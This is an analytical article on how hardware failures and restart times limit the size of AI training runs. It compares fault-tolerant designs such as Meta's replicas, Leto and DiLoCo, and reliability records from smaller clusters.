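Epoch AI looks for the cluster size at which the mean time between interruptions, H/N, has shrunk to c, the time training stops for each save:

H / N = c, so N = H / c

If H is 50,000 GPU-hours, N is 72 million with Llama 3's 2.5-second save to storage and 562 million with a 0.32-second save to other GPUs' memory.

At this size, Epoch AI's general formula for the best checkpoint interval would have the job save after every 2.5 seconds of training and spend 37% of its time on training that it keeps. With steps of 20 seconds, the job couldn't save that often, because it can save only complete steps. With an interruption every 2.5 seconds, only about one attempt in 3,000 would complete a step, and each step would take two hours on average.

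The calculation also leaves out restarts. Replacing the 2.5 seconds with Epoch AI's own estimate of five minutes for reading the checkpoint back lowers the limit from 72 million GPUs to 600,000.

Epoch AI is right that saving checkpoints won't limit the size of a run. A developer with millions of GPUs would also train a larger model, but under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the checkpoint grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs. Epoch AI's limit then rises to between 94 billion and 9 sextillion GPUs, depending on how the network grows. Nobody could build such a cluster, but these figures show that saving gets easier relative to cluster size.

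Spare servers make a large run more expensive, but they don't cap its size either. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of a million GPUs needs 480 spare servers, or about 0.4%, if each replacement takes a day. Meta's planners prefer 12.5%, but even that share stays roughly constant as a cluster grows.

### The limit set by restarting

Meta's 44% is (18 − 10)/18, for a ten-minute restart every 18 minutes. With M as the time between interruptions and R as the restart time, the general formula is

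effective training time = 1 − R/M

*Leto* derives the same formula, assuming that R is shorter than M and that no failure arrives during the recovery from another. R was at most 30% of M in *Leto*'s tests, but it is 56% in Meta's example.

The 18-minute figure is probably a projection from Meta's A100 clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked the failure model for those clusters only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. It also defines effective training time more strictly, subtracting time spent repeating work, saving checkpoints and waiting for machines. By that definition, Meta's figure would be below 44%.

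Smaller synchronous jobs have done much better. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs reached 95 to 97% effective training time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center and reached 93% goodput. However, Google's system could sometimes continue with fewer chips after a failure.

Since M = H/N, the formula reaches zero when

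N = H / R

If a restart takes 10 minutes, this limit is 180,000 GPUs with one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours. With one per 54,000 GPU-hours, the rate on Meta's Prometheus cluster after later fixes, the limit is 324,000 GPUs. Neither Meta nor Epoch AI published these limits, which come from dividing the GPU-hours per interruption by the restart time in hours, using Meta's figures.

Adding GPUs stops helping once a job reaches half the limit. If L is the limit, N GPUs do the work of N × (1 − N/L) GPUs that never stop. With L at 180,000, the best size is 90,000 GPUs, which do the work of 45,000 that never stop. A job on 100,000 GPUs does the work of about 44,000, so the last 10,000 GPUs would slow training slightly.

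Near the limit, though, the formula overstates the time lost to restarts because it adds a full restart for every interruption, even one that occurs during another restart. The next table compares it with two other ways of counting. All three leave out the time spent on saves and repeated work.

| Assumption | Share of time spent training | With M = 18 and R = 10 minutes | At N = H/R | Most work possible if H/R is 180,000 |
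|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every interruption costs a full restart | 1 − R/M | 44% | 0% | That of 45,000 GPUs |
| Interruptions are random, and one during a restart makes it begin again | e^(−R/M) | 57% | 37% | That of 66,000 GPUs |
| Interruptions happen only during training | M/(M + R) | 64% | 50% | Approaches that of 180,000 GPUs |

Progress may therefore taper off instead of stopping when the job reaches H/R GPUs. But under all three assumptions, adding GPUs can't make the job do more work than H/R GPUs running without interruption.

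*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a Google simulation that shows this gradual decline. The simulation assumes one interruption per chip per year, or every 8,760 chip-hours, which is a higher rate than any of Meta's averages for large jobs. It also assumes that the job recovers within tens of seconds. Under these assumptions, ordinary synchronous training has a goodput of 72% on 150,000 chips, 38% on 600,000 and 18% on 2.4 million, so 16 times as many chips do only four times as much useful work. The results roughly fit M/(M + R) with a restart time R of 60 to 86 seconds.

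Real runs also lose time in ways these formulas leave out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day training run with 103 recoveries and a median restart time of 9.7 minutes. At that median, the restarts would take about 17 hours, or 3% of the run. But goodput, which the report defines as the share of time spent on steps kept in the final model, was only 77%. The remaining 20% or so of the run must have gone to discarded work, unusually long restarts and other stoppages.

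### Restart time grows too

The limits of 180,000 and 324,000 GPUs assume that a restart takes ten minutes at any cluster size, but larger clusters take longer to reconnect. If reconnection time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, from about 200 seconds at 98,000, and the rest of the restart takes the same time, the limits fall to about 152,000 and 226,000.

If the whole restart time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the limits fall to 134,000 and 180,000 GPUs. They then rise only with the square root of H, so doubling the hardware's reliability would raise them by 41%.

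In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case of this kind, with 600,000 GPUs, an interruption every five minutes on average and a restart time of an hour. A job that relied only on checkpoints completed no more than a few steps in the time other methods needed to finish training. If any interruption during a restart forces the restart to begin again, only about one attempt in 163,000 would succeed. An hour is a harsh assumption, since it requires the time for every part of a restart to grow in proportion to the cluster. But even a ten-minute restart would take twice as long as the average gap between interruptions.

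### Three ways to raise the limit

Reducing faults would allow larger training runs. Meta's best published rate, 83,500 GPU-hours per interruption, would raise the limit to about 500,000 GPUs with ten-minute restarts. With the same restart time, a job on a million GPUs would need about 1.7 million GPU-hours per interruption, 20 times Meta's best rate, to spend 90% of its time training.

With one interruption every 54,000 GPU-hours, the same job would need to restart in about 19 seconds. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* reports that Nvidia's standard software needs more than four minutes just to connect 96,000 GPUs, although Meta has since sped this up. TrainMover's 20-second restarts on 1,024 GPUs are close to the target, but that time excludes finding the fault.

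Moderate improvements would still help at today's scale. *Leto* measured a recovery time of 88 seconds, including repeated work, on 64 GPUs with in-memory checkpoints and prepared spares. On 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 14 minutes, recoveries that long would take up 10.6% of the time. It is unknown whether a job that large could recover so quickly.

Healthy replicas can keep training while a failed one recovers. Meta estimates that this would raise effective training time on 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%.

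Prometheus may already use some of these improvements. With one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours and ten-minute restarts, a synchronous job could match the cluster's reported goodput of 85% on at most about 42,000 GPUs. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Meta probably ran the reported job on a small part of it, restarted much faster, or kept some GPUs training through failures.

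### Power, chips and data

In a 2024 study of what could limit training runs through 2030, Epoch AI examined power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", the minimum time a model needs for each training step. It did not include hardware failure. The table gives the largest run each constraint would allow, in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Llama 3's largest run took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

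| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

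Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

With today's restarts, failures would limit training more tightly than any of these other limits. By Meta's formula, a cluster at a limit of 324,000 GPUs does at most as much work as 81,000 GPUs that never stop. If each of those 81,000 does 400 trillion operations per second, about what Llama 3's GPUs achieved, nine months of training comes to 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips eight times as fast would raise this to 6 × 10²⁷, still below the lowest estimate in the table.

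Developers can shorten restarts largely by improving software, while increasing the supply of power and chips requires new construction. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. It expects each tenfold increase in computing to add about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

More recent evidence also points to physical supply as a limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that by 2030 the largest system could need two million chips, 9 gigawatts and about $200 billion of hardware, and that power will be the main constraint. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs to a shortage of GPUs,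 the time needed to build data centers, and cheaper ways to improve models.

AI data centers are still growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Because capacity is growing faster than power, some of the growth must come from more efficient chips, which keeps down the number of parts that can fail.

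Even so, at one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours, a synchronous job on two million chips would stop every 97 seconds. To spend 90% of its time training, it would have to find each fault, replace the machine and restart within ten seconds. A developer using that many chips in one job will almost certainly need a design that keeps most of them training when one fails.

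## Training that continues while some machines are down

Several designs let most of a job's chips keep training while a few recover. Meta's design removes only the faulty replica. Meta has tested it on about 98,000 GPUs and estimates that it would raise effective training time at that scale from 44% to 80%. Google's looser design kept 88% of its goodput in a simulation of 1.2 million chips, but its real experiments used only on the order of a thousand.

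### Meta's fault-tolerant replicas

Replicas in ordinary data parallelism hold identical copies of the model and communicate only to combine their gradients. Salpekar and colleagues use this to contain failures. They place each replica within one building or zone, so only gradients travel between buildings, where messages take about 30 times as long as within a rack. Each GPU exchanges gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas. With 12 replicas, each all-reduce between replicas therefore has 12 members, and the job can change which replicas take part without reconnecting all its GPUs.

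Nvidia's standard communication software can't easily drop a member because it runs mostly on the GPUs, which handle complex decisions poorly, such as how to treat different kinds of error. Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which CPUs manage the connections and GPUs move the data. In tests with 2 to 16 members, it was at most 7% slower than Nvidia's version.

A failure and recovery work like this:

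1. At the start of each step, one GPU in each replica reports the replica's next step number to a shared service. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy.
2. The healthy replicas train on their own data and begin exchanging gradients.
3. If a GPU has failed, the exchange stalls. After 60 seconds, the others drop its replica.
4. In each surviving replica, the lead GPU asks the rest whether they finished the exchange. If all of them did, the replica updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
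5. The failed replica gets replacement machines and restarts while the others train.
6. When it is ready, it copies the state from the end of the last completed step from a healthy replica. Meanwhile, the healthy replicas train the next step.
7. The returning replica has done no training in that step, so it sends a gradient of zero. The all-reduce gives every replica the same total, and all of them make the same update.

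The zero gradient solves a timing problem. By the time a returning replica has copied the model, the others have nearly finished another step, so the copy is already out of date. Suppose the copied parameters are θ and the 11 healthy replicas compute gradients g₁ to g₁₁. Every replica, including the returning one, receives

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

All 12 then apply G to θ and reach the same new parameters. Surviving replicas can also end up a step apart if some finished the exchange before the failure and others did not. Those behind catch up in the same way.

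The job still uses all its training data because a returning replica resumes its own share where it left off. A replica that failed much more often than the others would therefore finish late, but Salpekar and colleagues say this is rare.

With more replicas, each failure stops a smaller part of the job. But every replica has to store the whole model and its optimizer state, so smaller replicas run short of memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimizer state to the servers' main memory.

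### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta first tested the software on CPUs that simulated a much larger job. With 100,000 simulated GPUs, agreeing on which replicas were healthy took nine seconds, almost half the duration of a normal training step. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and it later took the same time on the real cluster.

The real test used 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s, spread over four buildings, to train a model with several trillion parameters. Without failures, the job ran as fast as ordinary synchronous training. When engineers killed one replica, the remaining 11 eventually continued at the same speed per GPU, but the whole job stopped twice:

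- It stopped for about three minutes after the failure. The 60-second timeout caused part of this delay. Another 45 seconds came from software that prevents abrupt changes in power draw, and 45 more from a bug.
- It stopped for about 100 seconds when the replica returned, partly because the replica's first step was slow.

Meta has since found fixes for both 45-second delays but has not repeated the test. Meta appears to have assumed that the fixes work when it calculated its published total of three minutes per failure.

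Let S be the time the whole job stops, R the time needed to repair a replica, n the number of replicas and M the time between failures. During the rest of the repair, only one replica is missing, so

effective training time = 1 − (S + (R − S)/n) / M

With S at 3 minutes, R at 10, n at 12 and M at 18, this gives 80%. Salpekar and colleagues correctly report 80%, but their printed calculation has 11/18 instead of 11/12 and would give 68%.

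The next table applies the formula to the test.

| | Time the whole job stops | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4.7 minutes | 72% |
| With both fixes, as Meta expects | 3.2 minutes | 79% |
| As published | 3 minutes | 80% |

All three rows are based on a failure every 18 minutes. At the Prometheus rate of one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 28 minutes. With the published three-minute stop, the result would then be 87%, compared with about 64% for synchronous training.

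The scheme also raises the limit on cluster size, because each failure wastes the equivalent of 3.6 minutes of the whole job's time instead of 10. The limits of 180,000 and 324,000 GPUs for synchronous jobs rise to about 500,000 and 900,000.

These estimates rest on a single short run in which one replica failed. With failures every 18 minutes and ten-minute repairs, there is about a 40% chance that a second replica fails before the first returns, a case the large test did not include. Healthy replicas still wait for one another at every step, so one slow machine can slow the whole job. Most GPUs keep working during a repair, which makes the failure harder to see in the cluster's power draw.

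### Effects on the model

When a replica is missing, the model learns from less data in each step, and its gradients become noisier. Meta tested whether this does lasting harm by training models with 3 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) on 256 GPUs. Each run used 500 billion tokens, and engineers began removing replicas after 200 billion. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, and did this twice in every 11,000 steps.

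The removals caused brief fluctuations, which were larger when three replicas were missing. By the end, Salpekar and colleagues could not distinguish these runs from normal training by their loss or by their results on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. They reduced the fluctuations by scaling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the square root of the share of healthy replicas. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

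This is good evidence that missing replicas do little harm to small models. The effect might be different for a model with trillions of parameters, but almost no developer could afford to train one twice to find out. Developers regularly choose training settings from small experiments for the same reason.

### Goodput on Prometheus

In regular use, Meta's Prometheus achieves goodput of more than 85% in initial training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, but these figures don't show how much its fault-tolerant replicas contribute. Lee and colleagues credit the results to general work on stability and reliability, and ServerNews describes spare GPUs as only one of several measures.

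By the formula above, a job with fault-tolerant replicas could reach 85% on up to about 118,000 GPUs at the cluster's failure rate, compared with about 42,000 for a synchronous job with ten-minute restarts.

Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". Even at the improved rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a job using all of them would be interrupted every 3.2 minutes. That is less than the 3.6 minutes lost to each failure under the replica scheme, so Meta would have to shorten the stops considerably. It plans to start by replacing the 60-second timeout with faster fault detection.

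### Restarting only part of a reinforcement learning job

Reinforcement learning is naturally more tolerant of failures because some of its machines can work independently of one another. These machines generate answers, often using tools such as a code sandbox, while others use the scored answers to update the model. Restarting the whole job after a fault throws away unfinished answers, which can take minutes or hours to produce.

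*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustRL, which restarts only the group of machines that failed. If a training machine fails, RobustRL restarts the training group and can borrow a generating machine as the replacement, while the other generating machines continue. If a generating machine fails, another one takes over its unfinished answers. RobustRL also saves a checkpoint at every step, which is practical because steps are long and each save blocks training for less than five seconds.

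Detecting faults is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because an idle GPU may only be waiting for a tool to respond. RobustRL treats a training machine as failed after five minutes without matrix calculations. If a generating machine produces nothing for 60 seconds, RobustRL first checks whether the machine still responds.

In tests on 128 GPUs, Chen and colleagues killed all the training processes once every 10 steps. RobustRL kept effective training time above 80% on a mathematics task with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 60% for ByteDance's ByteRobust, which restarts the whole job. The comparison favors ByteRobust in one way, because the time it spent regenerating answers counted as effective. But failures were far more frequent than usual, and a design that isolates failures, as RobustRL does, gains the most when they are frequent.

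Chen and colleagues also cite 30 interruptions a week per 1,000 GPUs in training, compared with 2.2 on machines that only run models. The training figure is close to ByteDance's count of all failures, many of which came from users' code, so the difference in hardware reliability is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. Still, the machines that generate outputs in reinforcement learning can fail without stopping the others, which may help explain why Prometheus had higher goodput in reinforcement learning than in initial training.

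### Working around a failed machine

A replica with 8,192 GPUs is a large unit to lose to one fault. Other designs keep most of the replica running by giving the failed machine's work to other machines. Oobleck prepares several ways of dividing the model into pipeline stages and switches between them after a failure. ReCycle also adapts its pipelines. Bamboo has machines duplicate one another's calculations in advance, which slows training even when nothing fails. Salpekar and colleagues argue that rebuilt pipelines may be inefficient if they span buildings, and that changing the connections would still take a long time with Nvidia's software.

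Hu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MeCeFO*, keep the replica running by accepting less exact gradients. A neighboring machine takes over the failed machine's layers and copies their parameters from another replica. If it did both machines' work in full, it would take twice as long, and every GPU would have to keep half its memory free in case of a failure. MeCeFO instead takes three shortcuts on that machine:

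- In the backward pass, it skips the attention calculations. The model gets the gradients for those parameters only from unaffected replicas.
- In the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, it stores only the inputs and recalculates the intermediate results when it needs them.
- It approximates the gradients of the feedforward layers with smaller tables of numbers.

The choice of what to skip matters. In an experiment with a 130-million-parameter model, skipping attention disturbed training much less than the alternatives.

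When failures were frequent, training a 7-billion-parameter model with MeCeFO lost 4.18% of its throughput and produced a model of comparable quality. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, MeCeFO converges at the same rate as standard training. The proof describes how the error shrinks over many steps and does not guarantee an equally good model after a fixed amount of training. MeCeFO handles only isolated machine failures, so a developer would need another method for a failed switch or rack.

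### Recovery on the same hardware

When a fault stops the training program but leaves the GPU usable, the parameters in GPU memory may still be intact, but they are normally lost when the program exits. *Leto* describes a system in which a separate program owns that memory, so the parameters survive the crash. A second copy of the training program waits on the same GPUs with its connections already set up and takes over when the first fails, so the job doesn't have to load a checkpoint or repeat completed steps.

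The surviving state may be damaged or only partly updated, so Leto keeps extra data in main memory to reconstruct lost parts of GPU memory. It also updates the model in small pieces and records which ones are complete, so the new program can finish an interrupted update. If training needs more GPU memory, Leto frees the memory that the waiting program uses, which makes recovery slower.

Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems on clusters of 6 and 72 A100s with such a fault every ten minutes. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs and the same fault rate, it kept productive time above 95%, so each recovery took less than 30 seconds.

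The simulated figure applies only to faults that leave the hardware usable. For all others, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints. Suppose a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, and recovery takes 30 seconds when the hardware is still usable and ten minutes otherwise. Effective training time would be 56% if 22.7% of failures leave the hardware usable, as at ByteDance, and 83% if 73% do, as in the study of 256 GPUs. Leto could therefore be nearly as useful as Meta's replicas or much less so, depending on what share of a cluster's faults leave the hardware usable.

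The share of such faults may grow. *Leto* cites a study that found H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. Newer GPUs can often confine such an error to one program. Memory was also the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs.

### Loosely coupled training

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the need for replicas to wait for one another at all. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging gradients. The learners then compare how far their parameters have moved. If θ is the shared starting point and θₘ the result from learner m after H steps, the average movement across M learners is

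Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared parameters. This greatly reduces traffic between learners and makes training across distant sites practical. But in the original version, every learner had to wait for the others at each exchange, so one failure could stop them all.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the newest version, which removes that wait. A coordinator running on CPU-only machines combines updates from whichever learners are available. In its experiments, Google divided the model into 24 parts and exchanged one part per step, so each part was synchronized every 24 steps. Exchanges happen in the background. A learner that has been down copies its state from another learner before it rejoins.

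The next table gives more results from Google's simulation of one failure per chip per year. The baseline is "elastic" training, which also continues with fewer chips after a failure but briefly stops the whole job to reorganize.

| Simulated chips | Goodput, elastic training | Goodput, 2 learners | Goodput, 8 learners | Goodput, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
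| 600,000 | 69% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

This pattern arises because each of the eight learners has an eighth of the chips, so it fails an eighth as often as the whole cluster would, and each failure stops only that learner. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total therefore have the same goodput as a single elastic job with 150,000.

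These percentages are not comparable with Meta's 80%. At Google's assumed failure rate, one of 150,000 chips would fail every 3.5 minutes, and Meta's scheme would make almost no progress. But Google also assumes that reorganizing takes only tens of seconds, while Meta measured stops lasting minutes on a real cluster. The simulation covers only chip failures and slow chips, so its results hold only if the coordinator keeps working.

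High goodput doesn't help much if the learners drift so far apart that the model gets worse. Google tested this with a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. With eight learners and failures simulated at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. A model with 2.8 billion active parameters also scored within a point of ordinary training. Without simulated failures, results were comparable for models of up to 9 billion parameters, still far below frontier size.

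A further experiment shows that waiting for too few learners can harm the model. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of TPU that ran at different speeds. Goodput was 84% when the coordinator waited for all eight learners. Waiting for only one raised goodput to 100%, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait, which let more learners contribute without leaving any chips idle, kept goodput at 100% and raised the score to 37.0.

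Loosely coupled runs are also harder to reproduce, because the result depends on which learners contributed at each exchange. Google's system logs these events so that engineers can replay a run exactly.

### Comparing designs under the same failures

The published tests of these methods use different failures, hardware and measures of success. In FailBench, Aljbab and Barrak attempted a fair comparison by running different training designs on eight V100s, an older Nvidia GPU, under three patterns of crashes: one crash, two at once, and three 30 seconds apart. They tested several simpler ways to preserve or share work, but not Meta's replicas, MeCeFO, Leto, RobustRL or DiLoCo.

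The next table shows their results for ordinary data parallelism with a small model. Most of the restore times are calculated and leave out the time to reconnect the GPUs.

| Method | Extra training time without failures | Restore time | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save to disk every 100 steps | 0.5% | 0.16 seconds | About 50 |
| Copy to another server's memory every 100 steps | 3.8% | 0.02 seconds | About 50 |
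| Copy to two others every 100 steps | 6.8% | 0.02 seconds | About 50 |
| Copy to another server's memory every step | 372% | 0.02 seconds | At most 1 |
| Save only after a warning of a failure | 0% | 0.9 seconds | Almost none |

The 372% is due more to this implementation than to copying at every step, which ByteDance does in production with a slowdown of less than 0.9%. The slowdown also varied with the type of parallelism. Copying to another server's memory every 100 steps added 14% to training time when data, pipeline and tensor parallelism were combined, but 176% with tensor parallelism alone, where steps were much shorter.

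Aljbab and Barrak observed a recovery for only 10 of the 142 combinations in the study. They calculated the restore time for another 123, and the other nine could not work at all. When they timed restores separately, the restores took 20 to 120% longer than calculated.

The tests with several crashes are more informative about large clusters, where repairs often overlap. Only the design in which each GPU averages its parameters with its neighbors recovered every time. After three crashes, it resumed within about four seconds on average and completed all 2,000 steps in each of five runs. Ordinary data parallelism did not recover after two crashes, even with two extra copies of the state, because the surviving GPUs could not form a new group to use them.

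After a single crash, the neighbor-averaging design processed 18% more data per second because some GPUs had fewer partners to wait for, but it did not clearly learn faster. Its loss fell by 0.130 over the test period, compared with 0.126 without a crash, and the difference could be due to chance.

Recovery time also depends more on reconnecting machines than on restoring a checkpoint. A checkpoint in memory restores about nine times as fast as one on disk, but if reconnecting takes even two seconds, using memory makes total recovery only about 7% faster. Meta needed about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 GPUs, so at that scale keeping healthy machines connected saves far more time than loading checkpoints faster.

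## Reliability for developers with smaller clusters

A training run on 1,000 GPUs loses little time to failures, even if each restart takes an hour or two. Developers with smaller clusters lose more time to slow repairs, missing spares and badly run rented machines. They can fix much of this with automation and a better cloud provider. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) write in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that cost and engineering complexity have largely kept large-model training in the private sector. The evidence supports them on cost, but reliability is a much weaker barrier below about 1,000 GPUs. Developers start needing to do their own reliability work somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 GPUs.

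### The same training on fewer GPUs

Suppose a developer needs 10 million GPU-hours, about a third of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, and has one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. Training would be interrupted about 200 times on a cluster of any size. On 10,000 GPUs, training takes six weeks and stops every five hours. On 1,000 GPUs, it takes 14 months and stops about every two days.

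If each restart takes 10 minutes, the 200 restarts take 33 hours in total on either cluster. That adds 3.3% to the training time on 10,000 GPUs but only 0.33% on 1,000. In general, with N GPUs, a restart time of R hours and H GPU-hours per interruption,

extra time = R × N / H

The next table applies this formula with H at 50,000. The results are calculated, not measured, and leave out repeated work.

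| Time per restart | 500 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs | 4,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.17% | 0.33% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 hour | 1% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 16% | 64% | 160% |

For a small team, staffing and automation matter more than the hardware failure rate. If a fault happens at night and nobody is on call, the team might take eight hours to restart the job. On 1,000 GPUs, delays of that length would add 16% to training time. Making the hardware twice as reliable would cut this to 8%, while a script that restarts the job in 10 minutes would cut it to 0.33%.

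Small jobs can also save checkpoints less often. The developers of BLOOM, who trained it on 384 GPUs of a French public supercomputer in 2022, saved every three hours. At the same failure rate, repeating an hour and a half of work after each interruption would have added only about 1.2% to the training time.

Figures from companies that sell reliable clusters can make failures look more frequent than they are. *Fault-tolerant training*, a page by the cloud provider Nebius, uses a figure of 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 GPUs, which comes from Meta's A100 records and is unusually short. About 29 hours is more realistic.

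The 14 months are a bigger obstacle than the restarts. A developer with 1,000 GPUs would probably choose a smaller model instead of waiting that long.

### Runs on about 500 GPUs

The best record of failures on a small cluster is Lablup's account of training Solar Open on 480 B200s. Lablup counted 17 hardware failures, but 23 training sessions ended abnormally in 1,294 hours, or one every 56 hours. That is about 27,000 GPU-hours per stop, roughly half of Llama 3's figure.

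Each stop took much longer than 10 minutes. In 17 cases, staff restarted training by hand, with a median downtime of 3.3 hours and a maximum of 53 hours. Some of the longest waits followed faults at night or on weekends. The job also repeated about an hour of work per stop on average. If every stop had the median downtime, these losses would come to about 7% of the time, and the few very long stops would push the total higher.

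Lablup's comparison of automatic and manual restarts overstates how much the automatic ones helped. When a session failed, the system retried about every 10 minutes. Four of the 12 sequences of retries got training running again, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours. Lablup compares this 33% success rate with 12.5% for sessions that staff started by hand, but a sequence can include many attempts. Only 4 of the 61 automatic retries (6.6%) succeeded, and one sequence failed 30 times in a row.

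Most of the unsuccessful sequences involved software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. In another case, nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement, so the job was short of machines for hours. Automation therefore saves the most time on brief faults, and people still have to diagnose the rest.

An eight-hour restart is realistic. Before Lablup and its partners fixed their storage problem, loading the data took more than eight hours each time training started. The servers made huge numbers of small, scattered reads, which overloaded the system that keeps track of files. After engineers split the files differently and adjusted the storage, loading took less than eight minutes.

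*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement at the same scale, used to train an open model with 65 billion parameters on 480 A100s in Nvidia's cloud. The team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. Hardware problems came up almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. At one problem a week, the cluster would run about 81,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, but the team gives no exact count of problems. Its list of failures also includes full disks and cloud service outages.

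Older runs spent much more time stopped. Meta's OPT-175B, trained on about 1,000 A100s in 2021, was running only 59% of the time. At one stop per 50,000 GPU-hours, each stop would have had to last about 35 hours to explain this. So the job must have stopped far more often, taken very long to repair, or paused for other reasons, such as unstable training. Meta had plenty of money and engineers, so the low figure is probably due more to the tools of the time than to the size of the developer.

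### Public supercomputers and new hardware

The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of whether a public institution can manage a larger run. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center trained its 70-billion-parameter version on Alps, a supercomputer they share with other scientists. According to Coles and colleagues, the run used more than 6 million GPU-hours over about three months, on up to 4,096 GPUs. They don't say how often it was interrupted, but a rate of one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours would mean about 120 in total.

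Much of the trouble came from software that behaved differently at this scale:

- A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing servers. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that the center had validated for Alps didn't include it. Engineers worked around the bug by changing Nvidia's driver.
- A fault in Nvidia's compiler, which was hard to reproduce in tests, made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup.
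- Other users' jobs slowed down the shared storage, so the team moved the training data to faster drives.
- Network congestion delayed small control messages that the GPUs' data transfers depended on. The center found the cause together with its suppliers.

The team handled restarts with standard tools. Jobs on Alps have a time limit, so the training script saved a checkpoint shortly before the limit, and Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, then started the next job automatically. This setup also limited the damage from faults.

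The result compares reasonably well with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its 70-billion-parameter base model averages 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, against 67.3% for Llama, and 58.9% on tests of factual knowledge, against 66.7%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the next 70-billion-parameter model used 2,048 GPUs of the same machine, and that the center could reuse what it had learned because the machine had changed little.

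Reliability can improve quickly even on new hardware. The platform in *SIGMA* ran large jobs on about 1,700 to 2,100 early-life accelerators. Between March and July 2025, the longest time a single job ran without failing rose from 24 to 80 hours, after operators began testing servers before assigning them to jobs. This maximum is weak evidence of how long a typical job ran. The average time to return a faulty server to use also fell, from 56 hours to 5. The remaining repair time depended mainly on when outside technicians could service the accelerators.

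All these records come from teams that finished a model or got their cluster working well. Developers who gave up because of failures are less likely to publish, so hardware failures may be a bigger barrier than these cases suggest.

### What a start-up learned on 6,144 GPUs

Reflection, a start-up, trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on a cluster more than 10 times the size of Lablup's. The company had engineers on call, formal handovers between shifts, a shared logbook of failures and its own scheduler. Two of the 18 servers in each rack were spares, which ran less urgent work until the main job needed them.

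According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the cluster did other work for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days. Excluding that time, the run had one recovery per 29,000 GPU-hours, close to Lablup's rate, and goodput of about 83% instead of 77%.

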